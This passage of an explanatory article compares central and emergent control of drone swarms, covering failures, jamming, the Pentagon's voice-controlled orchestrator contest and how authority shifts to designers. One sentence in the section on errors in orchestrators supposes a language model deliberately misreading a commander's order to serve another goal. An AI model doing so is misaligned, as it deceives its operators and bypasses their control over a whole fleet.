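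In a typical drone show, the ground station loads each drone with its own trajectory and light colors before takeoff. The drones get the time from satellite navigation and start together. Each follows its own file, without information about the drones around it. This is why show drones can be cheap, an advantage that Vásárhelyi thinks people underrate. He says central control already handles several thousand drones, using stable radio networks and positions accurate to centimeters.

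Once the drones are in the air, the ground computer mainly monitors them. It compares their reported positions with the planned ones, and the operators can bring back a drone that strays. They don't need to redraw the picture when one drops out, because a shape such as a lantern is still recognizable with a few points missing. In Hefei, only about one drone in a thousand failed to take off.

The Hefei show raised the single-computer record by 42 percent in less than four months. Guinness World Records' *Most multirotor/drones airborne simultaneously from a single computer (outdoors)* lists the earlier record as 15,947 drones, flown over Liuyang in October 2025. The Sichuan show still holds the overall record, but Guinness World Records lists it in a different category, without the words "single computer", and credits it partly to SLAM, a technique in which a robot maps its surroundings while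 locating itself on the map. Those drones may do more of their own navigation than show drones usually do.

### From spoken orders to tasks

A commander in a fire or a battle cannot write a script in advance and may have no time to click through menus for each vehicle. An orchestrator is central mission control software that turns a commander's intent, spoken or written in ordinary language, into tasks for a mixed fleet, such as aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* places it above the control of individual vehicles, and commanders would set objectives and limits and leave the tactical details to the machines.

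The work divides into layers. Speech recognition turns the commander's voice into text. A language model turns the text into a structured order that lists the vehicles, the action, the time limits and the exceptions. A planner then loops through assignment, trajectory planning and conflict checks. Another program converts the plan into commands that each type of vehicle accepts, and reports go back to the commander.

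The United States is holding a contest to build a central mission controller. On January 13, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of US Special Operations Command. DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) lists awards of up to $100 million and an application deadline of January 25. The contest runs in rounds called sprints. Companies that fail a sprint are eliminated, and none can join after the first.

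The software has to accept voice, text and touch, work with many kinds of vehicle and coordinate them as a fleet. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the warfare group, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. He also wanted the human to understand at all times what the system is doing and why. According to NextGen Defense, companies had to deliver only software, and it had to fit existing military vehicles with few changes.

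Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes two sample orders from the detailed guidance for companies. One places "crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal line. The other has the vehicles hold position, save their batteries and wait unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo. The orchestrator must also work when radio contact is intermittent, and may eventually have to run without any connection to a remote data center. The display must accurately show which vehicles are in contact and what they are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". For example, a commander who saw twenty green icons would wrongly assume control of all twenty drones if five had stopped responding a minute earlier.

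The organizers planned five phases over six months, starting with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. Ten months after the launch, they had not published results. In a November 19 announcement, relayed by Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon described the program as advancing and promised results when the challenge is complete. The article quotes Max Strasiser, who is also chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon team that is setting up a single headquarters for the military's scattered drone programs. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 1, 2027 as the target for the new command to begin operating.

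### The AI developers and their layers

Several of the best-known AI developers entered the contest, and they disagreed about which layers should use their models. Most of the details come from Bloomberg's reporters, who relied on documents they had seen and unnamed sources.

OpenAI, a partner in two of the bids that the Pentagon selected, chose the narrowest role. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. DroneDJ's *SpaceX, xAI join secretive $100M drone challenge* explains that this layer is called "mission control" in the bid led by Applied Intuition, a maker of autonomous vehicles. The name is misleading because the layer only converts instructions, while other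 software does the planning.

SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI also won a place and are reportedly working on the whole project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

Anthropic applied but was not selected. It bid during a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, though Bloomberg could not establish why the bid failed. *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, NDTV's reprint of Bloomberg's report, cites a person familiar with the bid, who said the company's Claude model would have translated the commander's intent and also coordinated the fleet, a layer further down than OpenAI's part. According to that person, Claude would not have selected targets or made weapons decisions, and a human could have monitored and stopped the system.

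Google won a place in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but withdrew on February 11. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but internal records showed that the decision followed an ethics review, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints Bloomberg's reporting. A Google spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on projects where its models are most effective.

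Several defense officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands, not control how the drones behave. The limit is sensible because language models still make mistakes, but translation also involves choices. In the order about Line Bravo, some layer has to define what counts as a threat. If the language model does this while filling in the structured order, the planner will carry out the model's definition instead of the commander's. The contest's later phases also cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", so the winning software as a whole will have to handle targets even if its language model doesn't.

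### Old data, delays and wrong pictures

A central plan is always based on position reports that are out of date. Suppose a drone's report is one second old when the planner starts work, planning takes three seconds and the upload takes one. By the time its orders arrive, a drone flying at 10 meters per second is 50 meters from the position it reported. The planner can allow for this by estimating where each drone will be when its orders arrive. This works in steady flight but fails when a gust or an obstacle changes the drone's course, which is one reason to leave last-moment collision avoidance to the drones.

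Larger groups make the delay worse because more reports have to share the available radio time. If each report occupies a shared channel for 5 milliseconds, 200 drones reporting once a second fill the channel and leave no room for orders. The operator can add channels or have the drones report less often, but less frequent reports mean older data.

Old data can also make the planner send each drone to the wrong area. In the village example, suppose drone 2 lost radio contact 15 minutes ago and, following an earlier order, has flown around to the far side. It is now 1 kilometer from area B and 9 kilometers from area A. The planner still has its old position, so it chooses the plan that would have required 4 kilometers of flying if drone 2 had not moved. Drone 1 flies 2 kilometers to B, and drone 2, once it gets the message, flies 9 kilometers back to A, for a total of 11 kilometers. Sending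 drone 1 to A and drone 2 to B would have required only 2.

When an error in the common picture affects every drone equally, it is harder to notice than a late report. Operators commonly place a reference receiver at a known point on the ground, and the drones use it to correct their satellite positions to the centimeter. If someone enters that point's coordinates five meters too far east, the whole formation shifts by five meters. The drones keep their spacing, and every reported position matches the plan, so monitoring raises no alarm. The error might go unnoticed until a drone hits a lamppost it was supposed to clear by three meters.

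In an orchestrator, a mistake can enter before planning begins. If the speech layer transcribes "crafts 1 to 5" as "crafts 1 and 5", the planner can work correctly and still leave three boats behind. Reading the structured order back to the commander would catch many such errors but would take time. If a model misread an order in a way that served some other goal, the error would also pass through the planner to the whole fleet.

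### When the controller is lost

The controller can fail through a crash, a power cut or an attack. It doesn't have to be on the ground. A video the Pentagon released in January 2026 from the Swarm Forge experiments shows a "brain" drone leading three expendable attack drones against three simulated tanks. The narrator credited the leader with identifying what to hit, but Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the flight, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. A leader that flies with its followers is as exposed as they are, and if it crashes before passing on the targets, the others have no targets to attack.

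Vásárhelyi notes that engineers can build redundancy into centralized systems too. The usual method is succession, in which a backup takes over under rules that every member received before launch. The controller sends a short heartbeat signal, perhaps once a second, and keeps sending the backup a copy of the common picture and the current plan. If the backup misses, say, five heartbeats in a row, it declares itself the controller and starts planning from its copy. If the backup has also failed, the next member on a ranked list takes over.

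Choosing how many missed heartbeats trigger a takeover involves the same compromise as the fading claims in Horaira's simulated swarm. A longer wait avoids takeovers when only the radio has dropped out, but it leaves the drones without a planner for longer when the controller has failed.

A backup controller cannot tell a dead controller from a blocked radio link, because both produce silence. Suppose smoke and hills split the twenty wildfire drones into two groups. Eight can still reach the ground station, and twelve can reach only the backup, which is aboard one of them. If the backup simply takes over, the fleet has two controllers, and each may send a drone through the same gap in the ridge.

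The standard remedy in distributed computing is to let a controller give orders only while more than half of the original members, here at least eleven, support it. No drone may support two controllers at once. The backup has twelve supporters, so it can take command. The station has eight, so it must stop directing the group once it detects that too few drones are answering, and its eight drones then switch to their lost-link behavior. For a few seconds before that, both controllers may be sending orders. Each takeover also gets a higher number than the last, which the new controller attaches to its orders. When the two groups reconnect, drones reject orders with the old number, so the station cannot resume command by accident.

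The majority rule sometimes leaves the group without a controller in charge. If the group splits ten and ten, or if ten drones crash, no controller can get the eleven votes it needs. The drones must then land, return or switch to local rules, as in the design by Zhou and Hunt.

A backup controller that takes over also inherits any gaps in its copy of the plan. If the copy is half a minute old, the backup may send a drone to a stretch of fire line that another has just photographed, wasting a few minutes of battery. If the drones are armed, it might send one to a target that the operator canceled twenty seconds earlier. Engineers can prevent this by having the main controller wait for the backup to confirm each change before reporting it to the operator as complete. Every change then takes longer to confirm, and if the backup loses contact, the operator has to choose between waiting for it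 and continuing without a backup.

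## Performance when drones or radio links are lost

A central planner can base each decision on information from the whole group, but it needs a working link to every drone. An emergent swarm needs only short links between neighbors, but each drone decides with less information. How well either design copes depends on whether the group has lost a drone, a radio link or the controller.

### Messages and shared information

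Suppose 100 drones follow a central planner that updates its orders once a second. Each drone sends a report and receives an order, so 200 messages a second pass through one station. If each message takes 5 milliseconds, they fill a shared radio channel completely. In an emergent swarm, the 100 drones each broadcast once a second, and drones that are far apart can broadcast at the same time. A drone with ten neighbors in range shares the channel mainly with them, and their eleven broadcasts take 55 milliseconds of each second. The swarm can therefore grow without overloading the channel, as long as the drones don't crowd together.

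However, the local broadcasts may be longer. If drones broadcast claim tables like those in Horaira's simulation for a picture of 100 positions, a drone that hears ten neighbors receives 1,000 entries per cycle, while a central station would receive 100 short reports from the entire group.

Planning is also harder without shared information. Suppose two drones are searching opposite sides of a ridge, out of contact. If either sees smoke, exactly one should fly back to warn the crew while the other stays. If neither does, both should keep searching. A planner that receives both cameras' images can pick which drone to send. Without contact, each drone must follow a rule based only on what it sees, and no pair of such rules works in every case. For example, if both fly back whenever they see smoke, neither stays when both see it. If only drone 1 may fly back, the crew gets no warning when only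 drone 2 sees smoke.

A planner with all the information can choose the best actions for each situation separately. For drones out of contact, the designer has to write a table for each drone in advance, listing what it will do after each series of observations it might make. With two drones, changing an entry in one table can change which entries are best in the other, so the designer has to consider the tables together. If each drone looks for smoke four times and chooses between two actions after each look, there are about a billion possible tables per drone and more than a quintillion pairs.

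Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best plan, even for two agents, is among the hardest problems in a class called NEXP. No method can therefore solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agents pool everything they observe, the problem falls into a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is easier.

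This proof concerns the best possible plan in the worst case, but designers usually settle for rules that work well enough. The loss in practice can be modest. In *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Cooperative UAV Deployment* (2026), one learned controller lost about 10 percent of its ground coverage when each drone could see only part of the situation.

### Speed and resources when nothing fails

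*Safe and Energy-Aware Decentralized PDE-Constrained Optimization-Based Control of Multi-UAVs* (Niu and Notomista, 2026) compares central and decentralized control in a simulated wildfire with 2 to 10 water-carrying quadcopters. With ten drones, the central controller took 0.26 seconds to compute each step, while a typical drone needs new instructions about every 0.1 seconds. When each drone's movements were calculated on a separate processor core, the time stayed nearly constant as the group grew. The delay comes from a demanding calculation that models the drones and water as densities spread over the area. Simpler central planning, such as the Hungarian method, can be much faster.

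The decentralized controller also suppressed the fire better in nearly all cases, but it used more water and battery power. The central controller sometimes didn't send distant drones because closer ones could do the job with less effort. It also put out the main fire before turning to small hot spots. Under decentralized control, each drone planned as if its neighbors would release no water, so it sprayed more and earlier. This difference depends partly on the goals the researchers set. A central planner that gave more weight to speed and less to saving effort might have sent the distant drones too.

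*To Centralize or Not To Centralize* (Hu, Bruno and colleagues, 2018) found that central control made better decisions but scaled badly. Under central control, a server gave each task to the most suitable drone. In the distributed design, each drone took the next task it could perform from a shared list. The researchers tested 12 real drones and simulated much larger groups. Tasks generally finished sooner under central control, but the delay in assigning them rose quickly with group size. In groups of 10,000 or more, most tasks had long waits. The researchers estimated that faster networking and several schedulers working in parallel would remove much of this delay.

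In *On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds*, Meriaux, Wen and colleagues (2025) simulated robots exploring an unknown building. The robots had to keep every explored area in view while staying connected to each other. The central and decentralized planners both covered the whole space in all 1,500 test cases. On average, the central planner needed about 3,100 fewer steps, but the decentralized planner needed about 79 fewer robots at its peak because its robots kept rearranging themselves as they explored.

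Three other decentralized methods failed to cover the buildings reliably, as did two simple central ones. In one of the decentralized methods, simulated forces pushed the robots apart, and some got stuck where the forces balanced. The other two used learned behavior, and sometimes a robot stopped at the entrance and blocked the robots behind it. In the decentralized planner that succeeded, the robots shared their observations, headed for a common target and canceled any move that would break up the network. This planner had no central controller, but it needed a network connecting the whole group.

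### When radio links fail

Horaira tested 34 drones at four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, every message arrives. At the hardest, half the messages are lost, a radio reaches only ten times the radius of a drone, the drones' movements are six times noisier than at the easiest level, and each drone has only partial information. The table gives the share of 120 runs in which the drones filled at least 95 percent of the positions, and the median time in successful runs. Ten ticks represent about a second.

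| Controller | Easy | Normal | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central oracle | 100%, 94 ticks | 100%, 95 ticks | 100%, 96 ticks | 100%, 100 ticks |
| Horaira's controller, tuned | 100%, 103 ticks | 100%, 104 ticks | 100%, 140 ticks | 98%, 190 ticks |
| Auction-style, claims expire, tuned | 100%, 101 ticks | 100%, 104 ticks | 100%, 128 ticks | 99%, 183 ticks |
| Auction-style, claims never expire, untuned | 100%, 108 ticks | 100%, 110 ticks | 84%, 139 ticks | 5%, 204 ticks |

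The oracle is an idealized central planner used as a benchmark. Its links never fail, it always has every drone's position, and it receives news of every loss immediately and reassigns the drones without overhead. As conditions worsen, the other controllers have less information, while the oracle has as much as before.

The table therefore shows how much time the drones lose by relying on imperfect local information. The two tuned controllers took about 10 percent longer than the oracle at the normal level and 80 to 90 percent longer at the hardest. The results cannot show whether a real ground station would outperform the swarm. If half of all messages were lost, a report and the order answering it would both arrive only a quarter of the time, unless the station and drone sent them again. A station with the drones' short radio range, placed in the middle of the simulated area, could reach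 only about 3 percent of it.

The untuned auction-style controller failed mainly because its claims never expired, so one wrong claim could block a position permanently. When Horaira let the claims expire, without tuning the controller, success at the hardest level rose from 5 to 89 percent. But permanent claims worked best in a separate test with an even shorter radio range and 80 percent of messages lost. In that test, 97 percent of runs with permanent claims succeeded, compared with 77 percent for Horaira's tuned controller and 7 percent for the tuned auction-style one. With so few messages arriving, expiring claims probably made too many working drones look lost.

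Hu and colleagues tested a central controller with failing links by cutting off a random 10 percent of the drones every few seconds. The central controller gave the missing drones' tasks to others, but the distributed design could not. Its completed tasks took 56 percent longer on average than under central control, and 18 percent of its tasks never finished. Not every decentralized design has this weakness, since Horaira's drones can take over each other's positions when claims to them fade. In both studies, detecting missing drones and reassigning their work helped.

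A single failure can also cut off many drones at once. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) points out that a group that depends on a relay drone can split in two when the relay fails. Under central control, the drones beyond the relay lose contact with their planner. In an emergent swarm, the drones in each part can keep coordinating with one another, though the two parts may search the same ground.

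Central control can work well when a few links fail, because the planner can reassign tasks among the drones it can still reach. Local rules work better when most drones lose contact with the station but can still detect their neighbors by radio or sight.

### When drones are lost

After the simulated drones had formed their picture, Horaira removed half of them without notifying the rest. The oracle needed a median of 27 ticks to refill 90 percent of the most important positions. The tuned auction-style controller needed 128, and Horaira's controller needed 186. Horaira's controller spent about 40 percent of that time waiting for the lost drones' claims to fade.

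A real central planner would also need time to detect the losses. If it waited for five missed heartbeats at one per second, the oracle's 27 ticks would become about 77. That would still be faster than either swarm, provided the planner's links worked.

Spare drones can reverse this result. With 44 drones for 34 positions, Horaira's swarm needed 37 ticks to fill the gaps after losing a quarter of its members, while the oracle needed 64. The swarm was probably faster because spares were already waiting near the picture. The oracle's advantage also nearly disappeared when drones kept crashing and joining throughout the flight. The swarm kept 84 to 85 percent of the important positions filled, compared with 86 percent for the oracle. The oracle reassigned the whole group after every change, which kept many drones in transit.

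A damaged drone can cause more trouble than one that crashes. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes work by Winfield and Nembrini on a swarm in which one robot, working normally except that its wheels didn't turn, held the whole swarm in place. A flock with a cohesion rule could get stuck similarly around a drone that can hover but not travel.

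Adding more drones may not solve this problem. According to *Improved Swarm Engineering* (2020), Bjerknes and colleagues showed that larger swarms can be less robust than smaller ones. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) describes shutting down or abandoning faulty robots as a practical remedy for anchoring. Its own method deals with developing faults before they cause a failure, and in almost all tests it did at least as well as waiting for failures. Both remedies require a way to identify faulty robots.

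Central control also coped better with faulty parts in Gagliardi and Seminara's (2025) *Learning to crawl*, which simulates an octopus-inspired robot with a row of suckers joined by springs. A wave of contractions passes along the robot's body, and it learns by trial and error when each sucker should grip the ground so that it moves forward. In the distributed version, each sucker responds only to the springs next to it, while in the central version one controller uses the state of every spring to direct every sucker.

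With 12 suckers, the centrally controlled crawler was about 17 percent faster than the best distributed one. When one randomly chosen sucker at a time gripped or let go at random, the central version lost less than 10 percent of its speed and the distributed version lost about 20 percent. When the sucker at the head failed, the fully distributed crawler lost 60 percent of its speed, while a version with two controllers, each directing half the body, lost less than 20 percent. The two-controller version was also almost as fast as the version with one controller, and each of its controllers had to learn a table of about 2,000 entries instead of roughly 10 million.

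These results contradict the claim that decentralization is always more robust. A controller that receives information from the whole body can choose actions that still work when one part fails. The crawler only loosely resembles a drone swarm, since springs hold its parts together and its controller and internal links never fail. But a central planner with working links has a similar advantage when a drone crashes, because it can use information from the whole group to redistribute the work. Central control therefore tends to work better when drones are lost, unless spares are already close to where the group needs them.

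### When the controller is lost

The case for emergent swarms is strongest here because they have no controller to lose, whereas a centrally controlled group needs a backup controller or local rules to fall back on. This case rests mainly on how the designs work, since none of these comparisons included a failed central controller. Meriaux and colleagues say that decentralized systems cope better with controller failure but acknowledge that their evaluation did not measure this.

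*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) describes a hybrid in which robots form a hierarchy under a "brain" robot. If the brain fails, another robot immediately takes its place and the hierarchy reorganizes. The researchers demonstrated such replacements with real robots. They also tested the permanent loss of up to two-thirds of a group and temporary system-wide failures of communication or vision. A design like this removes much of the emergent swarm's advantage, although a new brain can direct only the robots it can reach.

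An emergent swarm may also depend on something all its members share. In their decentralized wildfire controller, Niu and Notomista had to send every drone the boundaries of the area too hot to enter, because a drone with only local information might not find a safe route to the charger. If that broadcast stopped, the whole swarm could use outdated boundaries.

### Why jamming moves decisions aboard

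Jamming drowns out radio signals with stronger ones. If it blocks a drone's link to the station, the drone receives no new orders, just as if the controller had failed.

Links between neighboring drones are harder to jam than links to a central station because they are shorter. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of distance, so a signal from a neighbor 10 meters away arrives 10,000 times stronger than one sent at the same power from a station a kilometer away. A jammer that cuts off the station may leave the local links working, although a more powerful or closer jammer could block those too. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* describes swarms that coordinate without radio messages as immune to jamming but less efficient. These swarms may still need another way to navigate if the jammer also blocks satellite signals.

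Military buyers expect an enemy to attack their radio links, so they have a stronger reason than most civilian operators to want drones that make decisions onboard. This is consistent with the Pentagon's request for decentralized drones that need little help from an operator. An emergent swarm is one way to keep decisions onboard, but one drone can instead carry the central planner, or each can take off with its own tasks already loaded. The advantage of a swarm that follows local rules is that it can still adapt without a link to a planner. In all three cases, jamming can also keep a stop order from reaching the drones.

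## Who decides what, and when, in each design

A drone that loses its link still acts on choices people made earlier, when they wrote its software or loaded its mission. One example mission shows who makes which choice under each design.

Suppose a fire service sends twenty drones to search a hillside for a missing hiker with a red backpack. One drone's camera picks up something red under a tree. Three other drones must fly there and photograph it from different sides so the rescue team can decide whether to climb up.

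### Seven decisions in one mission

This mission involves at least seven decisions. The table shows who typically makes each one, and when, under the four coordination models. Designers could make different choices in several of the cells.

| Decision | Central | Hierarchical | Consensus | Emergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Commander, before launch or in flight | Commander, before launch or in flight | Commander, before launch | Commander, before launch, from the tasks the designers wrote rules for |
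| Boundary of the search area | Commander, before launch or in flight | Commander, before launch or in flight | Commander, before launch | Commander or whoever loads the mission file, before launch |
| Who searches where | Planner, in flight | Top controller (squads) and squad leaders (drones), in flight | Drones bid in flight, using a formula from before launch | Each drone in flight, using spacing rules from before launch |
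| What counts as a find | Designers, before launch; planner or commander can check in flight | Designers, before launch; squad leader can check in flight | Designers, before launch; drones vote in flight | Designers, before launch |
| Which three converge | Planner, in flight | Squad leader, in flight | Drones bid in flight, using a formula from before launch | Each drone that receives the call, in flight, using odds from before launch |
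| Path | Planner, in flight | Squad leader or drone, in flight | Each drone, in flight | Each drone in flight, using rules from before launch |
| When to stop | Commander or planner, in flight | Commander or top controller, in flight | Drones vote in flight; designers set the required majority before launch | Each drone, at a time or battery limit from before launch |

Design-time authority is power that people exercise before launch, by writing rules, training models or setting parameters. Run-time authority is power that a person or machine exercises during the mission. Under central control, a person or machine can make or revise most decisions in flight. Drones in an emergent swarm also make choices in flight, but those choices follow from rules and parameters that people fixed before launch.

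A central planner is software too, and its designers chose what it minimizes. The two designs differ in whether anyone can change a decision in flight without changing the software. When a planner picks drones 4, 9 and 13, it lists them before they move, so the commander can replace 13 with 15. An emergent swarm has no such list, so a commander who wants drone 15 to go would have to send it an individual order, if the design accepts one, or change the rule on all twenty drones.

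Under all four models, programmers largely decide in advance what counts as a find. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of ordering a swarm to look for "red things" and form a protective boundary around them. Programmers first have to define both terms. If their definition of red is too narrow, the drones will fly past a faded backpack. A commander could correct this only by looking at images that the software had not flagged.

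### Menus, settings and boxes

People can still influence an emergent swarm during a mission. Verbruggen lists four ways: switching between programmed behaviors, changing the parameters of the rules, steering one member so that others respond to it, and adding virtual markers that attract or repel drones. All four influence the group indirectly, by changing what individual drones do or react to.

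Engineers set most parameters during development because the effect of changing them in flight is hard to predict. Verbruggen expects that operators on a battlefield will usually choose from a "playbook" of programmed tactics. The US Naval Postgraduate School was developing such playbooks in 2019. The tactics reflect what the designers intended, and the operator cannot write a new one during the mission if none of them suits the situation.

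Verbruggen, drawing on Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, describes a similar contrast between two American missile systems, neither of which is a swarm. On warships with the Aegis system, commanders write a doctrine for each new mission that specifies the possible operating modes and limits how the system may be used in particular situations. A person must also insert a physical key before the system can fire. Operators of the land-based Patriot system choose among programmed modes on a display and have much less freedom to adapt them. On this account, Aegis is meant to reflect the mission commander's intent, while Patriot reflects that of its designers and testers.

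The contrast is a matter of degree, since engineers also decided what an Aegis doctrine can contain. But quite different people can make the decisions before launch. If the fire crew can only press "search" or "return", the manufacturer has made most of them, perhaps years earlier. A commander who sets the boundary, color threshold and time limit on the morning of the launch decides more of what the swarm does, though it still follows the same kind of local rules. The commander also needs to understand how each setting affects the group, which is difficult with emergent behavior.

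The people who load the software also help determine what a swarm does, even if by mistake. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021) describes a test of Golden Horde, a program for guided bombs that coordinate after release. On December 15, 2020, an F-16 dropped two of these bombs, each carrying rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded in advance. The bombs detected a GPS jammer, but under those rules it was not the most important target, so their software selected two others. An incorrect software load kept the new targets from reaching the navigation system, and both bombs hit a failsafe location instead.

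Golden Horde also uses a playbook. Janes, a defense publisher, reports that the system can select only from set plays and cannot violate its rules of engagement. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that in the next test, with the software corrected, the bombs assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. The bombs therefore chose among targets in flight, but people had already decided which plays the bombs could use and how to rank the targets they found.

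The Perdix test shows how much control a commander can give up while keeping one firm limit. Planners had to replace individual flight plans, which would have set every drone's path in advance, with a box of airspace that restricted only where the drones could fly.

Inside the box, the drones arranged their own formation. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) quotes the Pentagon office behind Perdix as saying that the drones also decided collectively when a mission was complete and then flew on to the next one.

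Military pilots already work inside boxes. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that a fighter crew may search for targets anywhere within an assigned area. The crew uses its own judgment there, while a Perdix drone applies its programmers' rules. Replacing flight plans with a box therefore gives the programmers much of the authority that flight planners used to have. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Looming Swarm* (2019), Will Roper, who had run the Perdix office at the Pentagon, asked whether this software would belong to each weapon's own program or to a separate program that supplies many kinds of vehicle. The answer would determine who writes the rules and how many fleets use them.

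### Central training for drones that fly without a center

Designers can also train a swarm instead of writing its rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, simulated drones try actions, and a reward formula scores the results. A training program then adjusts the drones' policy, the function that turns what a drone observes into an action, so that they choose high-scoring actions more often.

In centralized training with decentralized execution, one training program has information about the whole simulated group, but each drone later flies using only what is available to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this the dominant approach for training cooperating agents. One common version works in four steps:

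1. The simulated drones act, each using its own observations.
2. A second neural network, the critic, receives the state of the entire simulation and estimates how much reward the team can still expect.
3. The training program compares the critic's estimates with the rewards the team receives and adjusts the policy accordingly.
4. After many repetitions, engineers copy the policy onto the drones and leave the critic behind.

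The difference between training and flight can be written as follows:

in training: expected team reward = V(s)

in flight: action of drone i = π(o_i)

Here s is the state of the whole simulation, V is the critic, o_i is what drone i observes and π is the policy. Many policies choose actions partly at random, in which case π gives the probability of each action.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces the idea to research on team decisions from the 1950s onward, in which someone works out a solution for the whole team and then gives each member a part. Amato distinguishes it from fully centralized methods, in which each agent's action can depend on every agent's information even during the mission, and from fully decentralized methods, in which the agents learn separately, without a central training phase.

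Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, trained drones in 1,024 parallel simulations to surround a moving target. Each pursuing drone applied its copy of the same policy to its own laser scans, its teammates' reported positions and velocities, and a prediction of where the target would go.

The researchers' reward formula rewarded the drones for closing in on the target, keeping a chosen average distance from each other, and approaching from different directions. It penalized them for getting close to obstacles and for every step that passed. At the end of each run, it applied a fixed score for a capture, collision, escape or timeout. In the tests, the target counted as captured when any one pursuer came within 1.4 meters of it.

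In the main simulated comparison, two pursuers caught the target in more than 94 percent of runs under every condition, even when it flew twice as fast as they could. They learned to trap it against the arena's boundary. The policy also worked outdoors, where two drones encircled a third among real obstacles. The pursuers received the target's position from a shared positioning system, so this flight did not test whether they could find it themselves.

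No central controller steered the drones in that flight, but the researchers had already decided how far apart the pursuers should be, how to weigh speed against safety and what counted as success. They also created a boundary by adding imaginary obstacle points to the drones' laser scans in a circle with a nine-meter radius, which the policy treated as a wall.

Changing a weight in the reward formula can change what the whole group does. Fan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment*, trained simulated drones to act as radio relays for moving users on the ground. Their formula was:

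reward = A × share of users covered − B × average distance to the nearest drone

The formula measures distance in multiples of a drone's coverage radius. Suppose one arrangement covers eight of ten users but leaves the other two far away, so the average distance is 1. Another covers seven users and leaves three just out of range, with an average distance of 0.7. If A is 1 and B is 0.1, the first arrangement scores 0.70 and the second 0.63. If B is 0.5 instead, the second scores higher, with 0.35 against 0.30. Whoever sets B decides whether the drones should cover one more user or stay closer to all users on average.

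The drones don't need the formula in flight, because training has already shaped the policy around it. A commander who disagrees with the weighting would normally need a policy trained with different weights. Central training is therefore the clearest case of authority moving to design time, since one program shapes every drone's behavior and then plays no part in the mission. If every drone carries the same policy, that shared software could also provide a way to capture the swarm.

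Schuety and Will (2018), two US Air Force officers, wanted to make this shift deliberately. *The American Way of Swarm* argues that the military should train its drones' algorithms as seriously as it trains its people, so that human controllers would have less to direct in battle. They used an evolutionary algorithm, as Vásárhelyi's team did for its flock, to train local rules for drones defending a base. After about two million simulated games, the trained defenders reduced average damage to the base by 78 to 82 percent against a standard opponent. The rules depended on how the game scored damage and which enemies it included, so anyone who changed either could have produced a different swarm. Schuety and Will left tests with real drones to future work.

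The word "decentralized" may describe only part of such a system. In *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management* (2026), each drone selects its own action, but all of them have access to shared information about the task. By contrast, the two rescue drones in *Coordinated Autonomous Drones for Human-Centered Fire Evacuation in Partially Observable Urban Environments* (2025) share observations and follow one joint policy, both in training and in flight. Both systems depend on central training.

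### Squad leaders and bids

A hierarchy divides run-time authority among its levels. In the backpack search, the leader of the squad that finds the object chooses which three drones converge. If the squad doesn't have enough drones nearby, the leader has to ask the top controller for help, and the top controller makes the choice.

Some hierarchies choose their own leaders, as in the design with a replaceable "brain" robot described in *Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (2024). The other robots report what they sense and "cede part of their autonomy to the brain robot". The brain chooses its own path, and the robots directly below it receive motion instructions relative to its position. Those robots then act as reference points for the robots below them.

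When the "brain" robot that leads the group fails, the nearest robot replaces it and keeps the same structure and mission goals, according to *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*. Designers write this replacement rule in advance. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention simpler rules, such as passing control to the robot with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. Under the tail-number rule, whoever numbers the drones sets the order of succession before launch, perhaps without realizing it.

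In a consensus design, the drones make decisions together during the mission, but the designers write the bidding formula. Suppose the drones need one more member to inspect the backpack, and the lowest bid wins. Drone 4 is 300 meters away and has used 60 percent of its battery. Drone 9 is 500 meters away and has used 10 percent. If the formula adds one point per meter and one per percent of battery used, drone 4 wins with 360 against 510. If each percent of battery counts for five points, drone 9 wins with 550 against 600. The drones hold a real auction in both cases, but the winner depends on how heavily the designers weighted battery use.

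Voting on what counts as a find works similarly. A designer might require three of five drones to agree that an object is a backpack. Requiring all five would cause fewer false alarms, but one badly placed camera could block a correct identification.

### Discretion under a central planner

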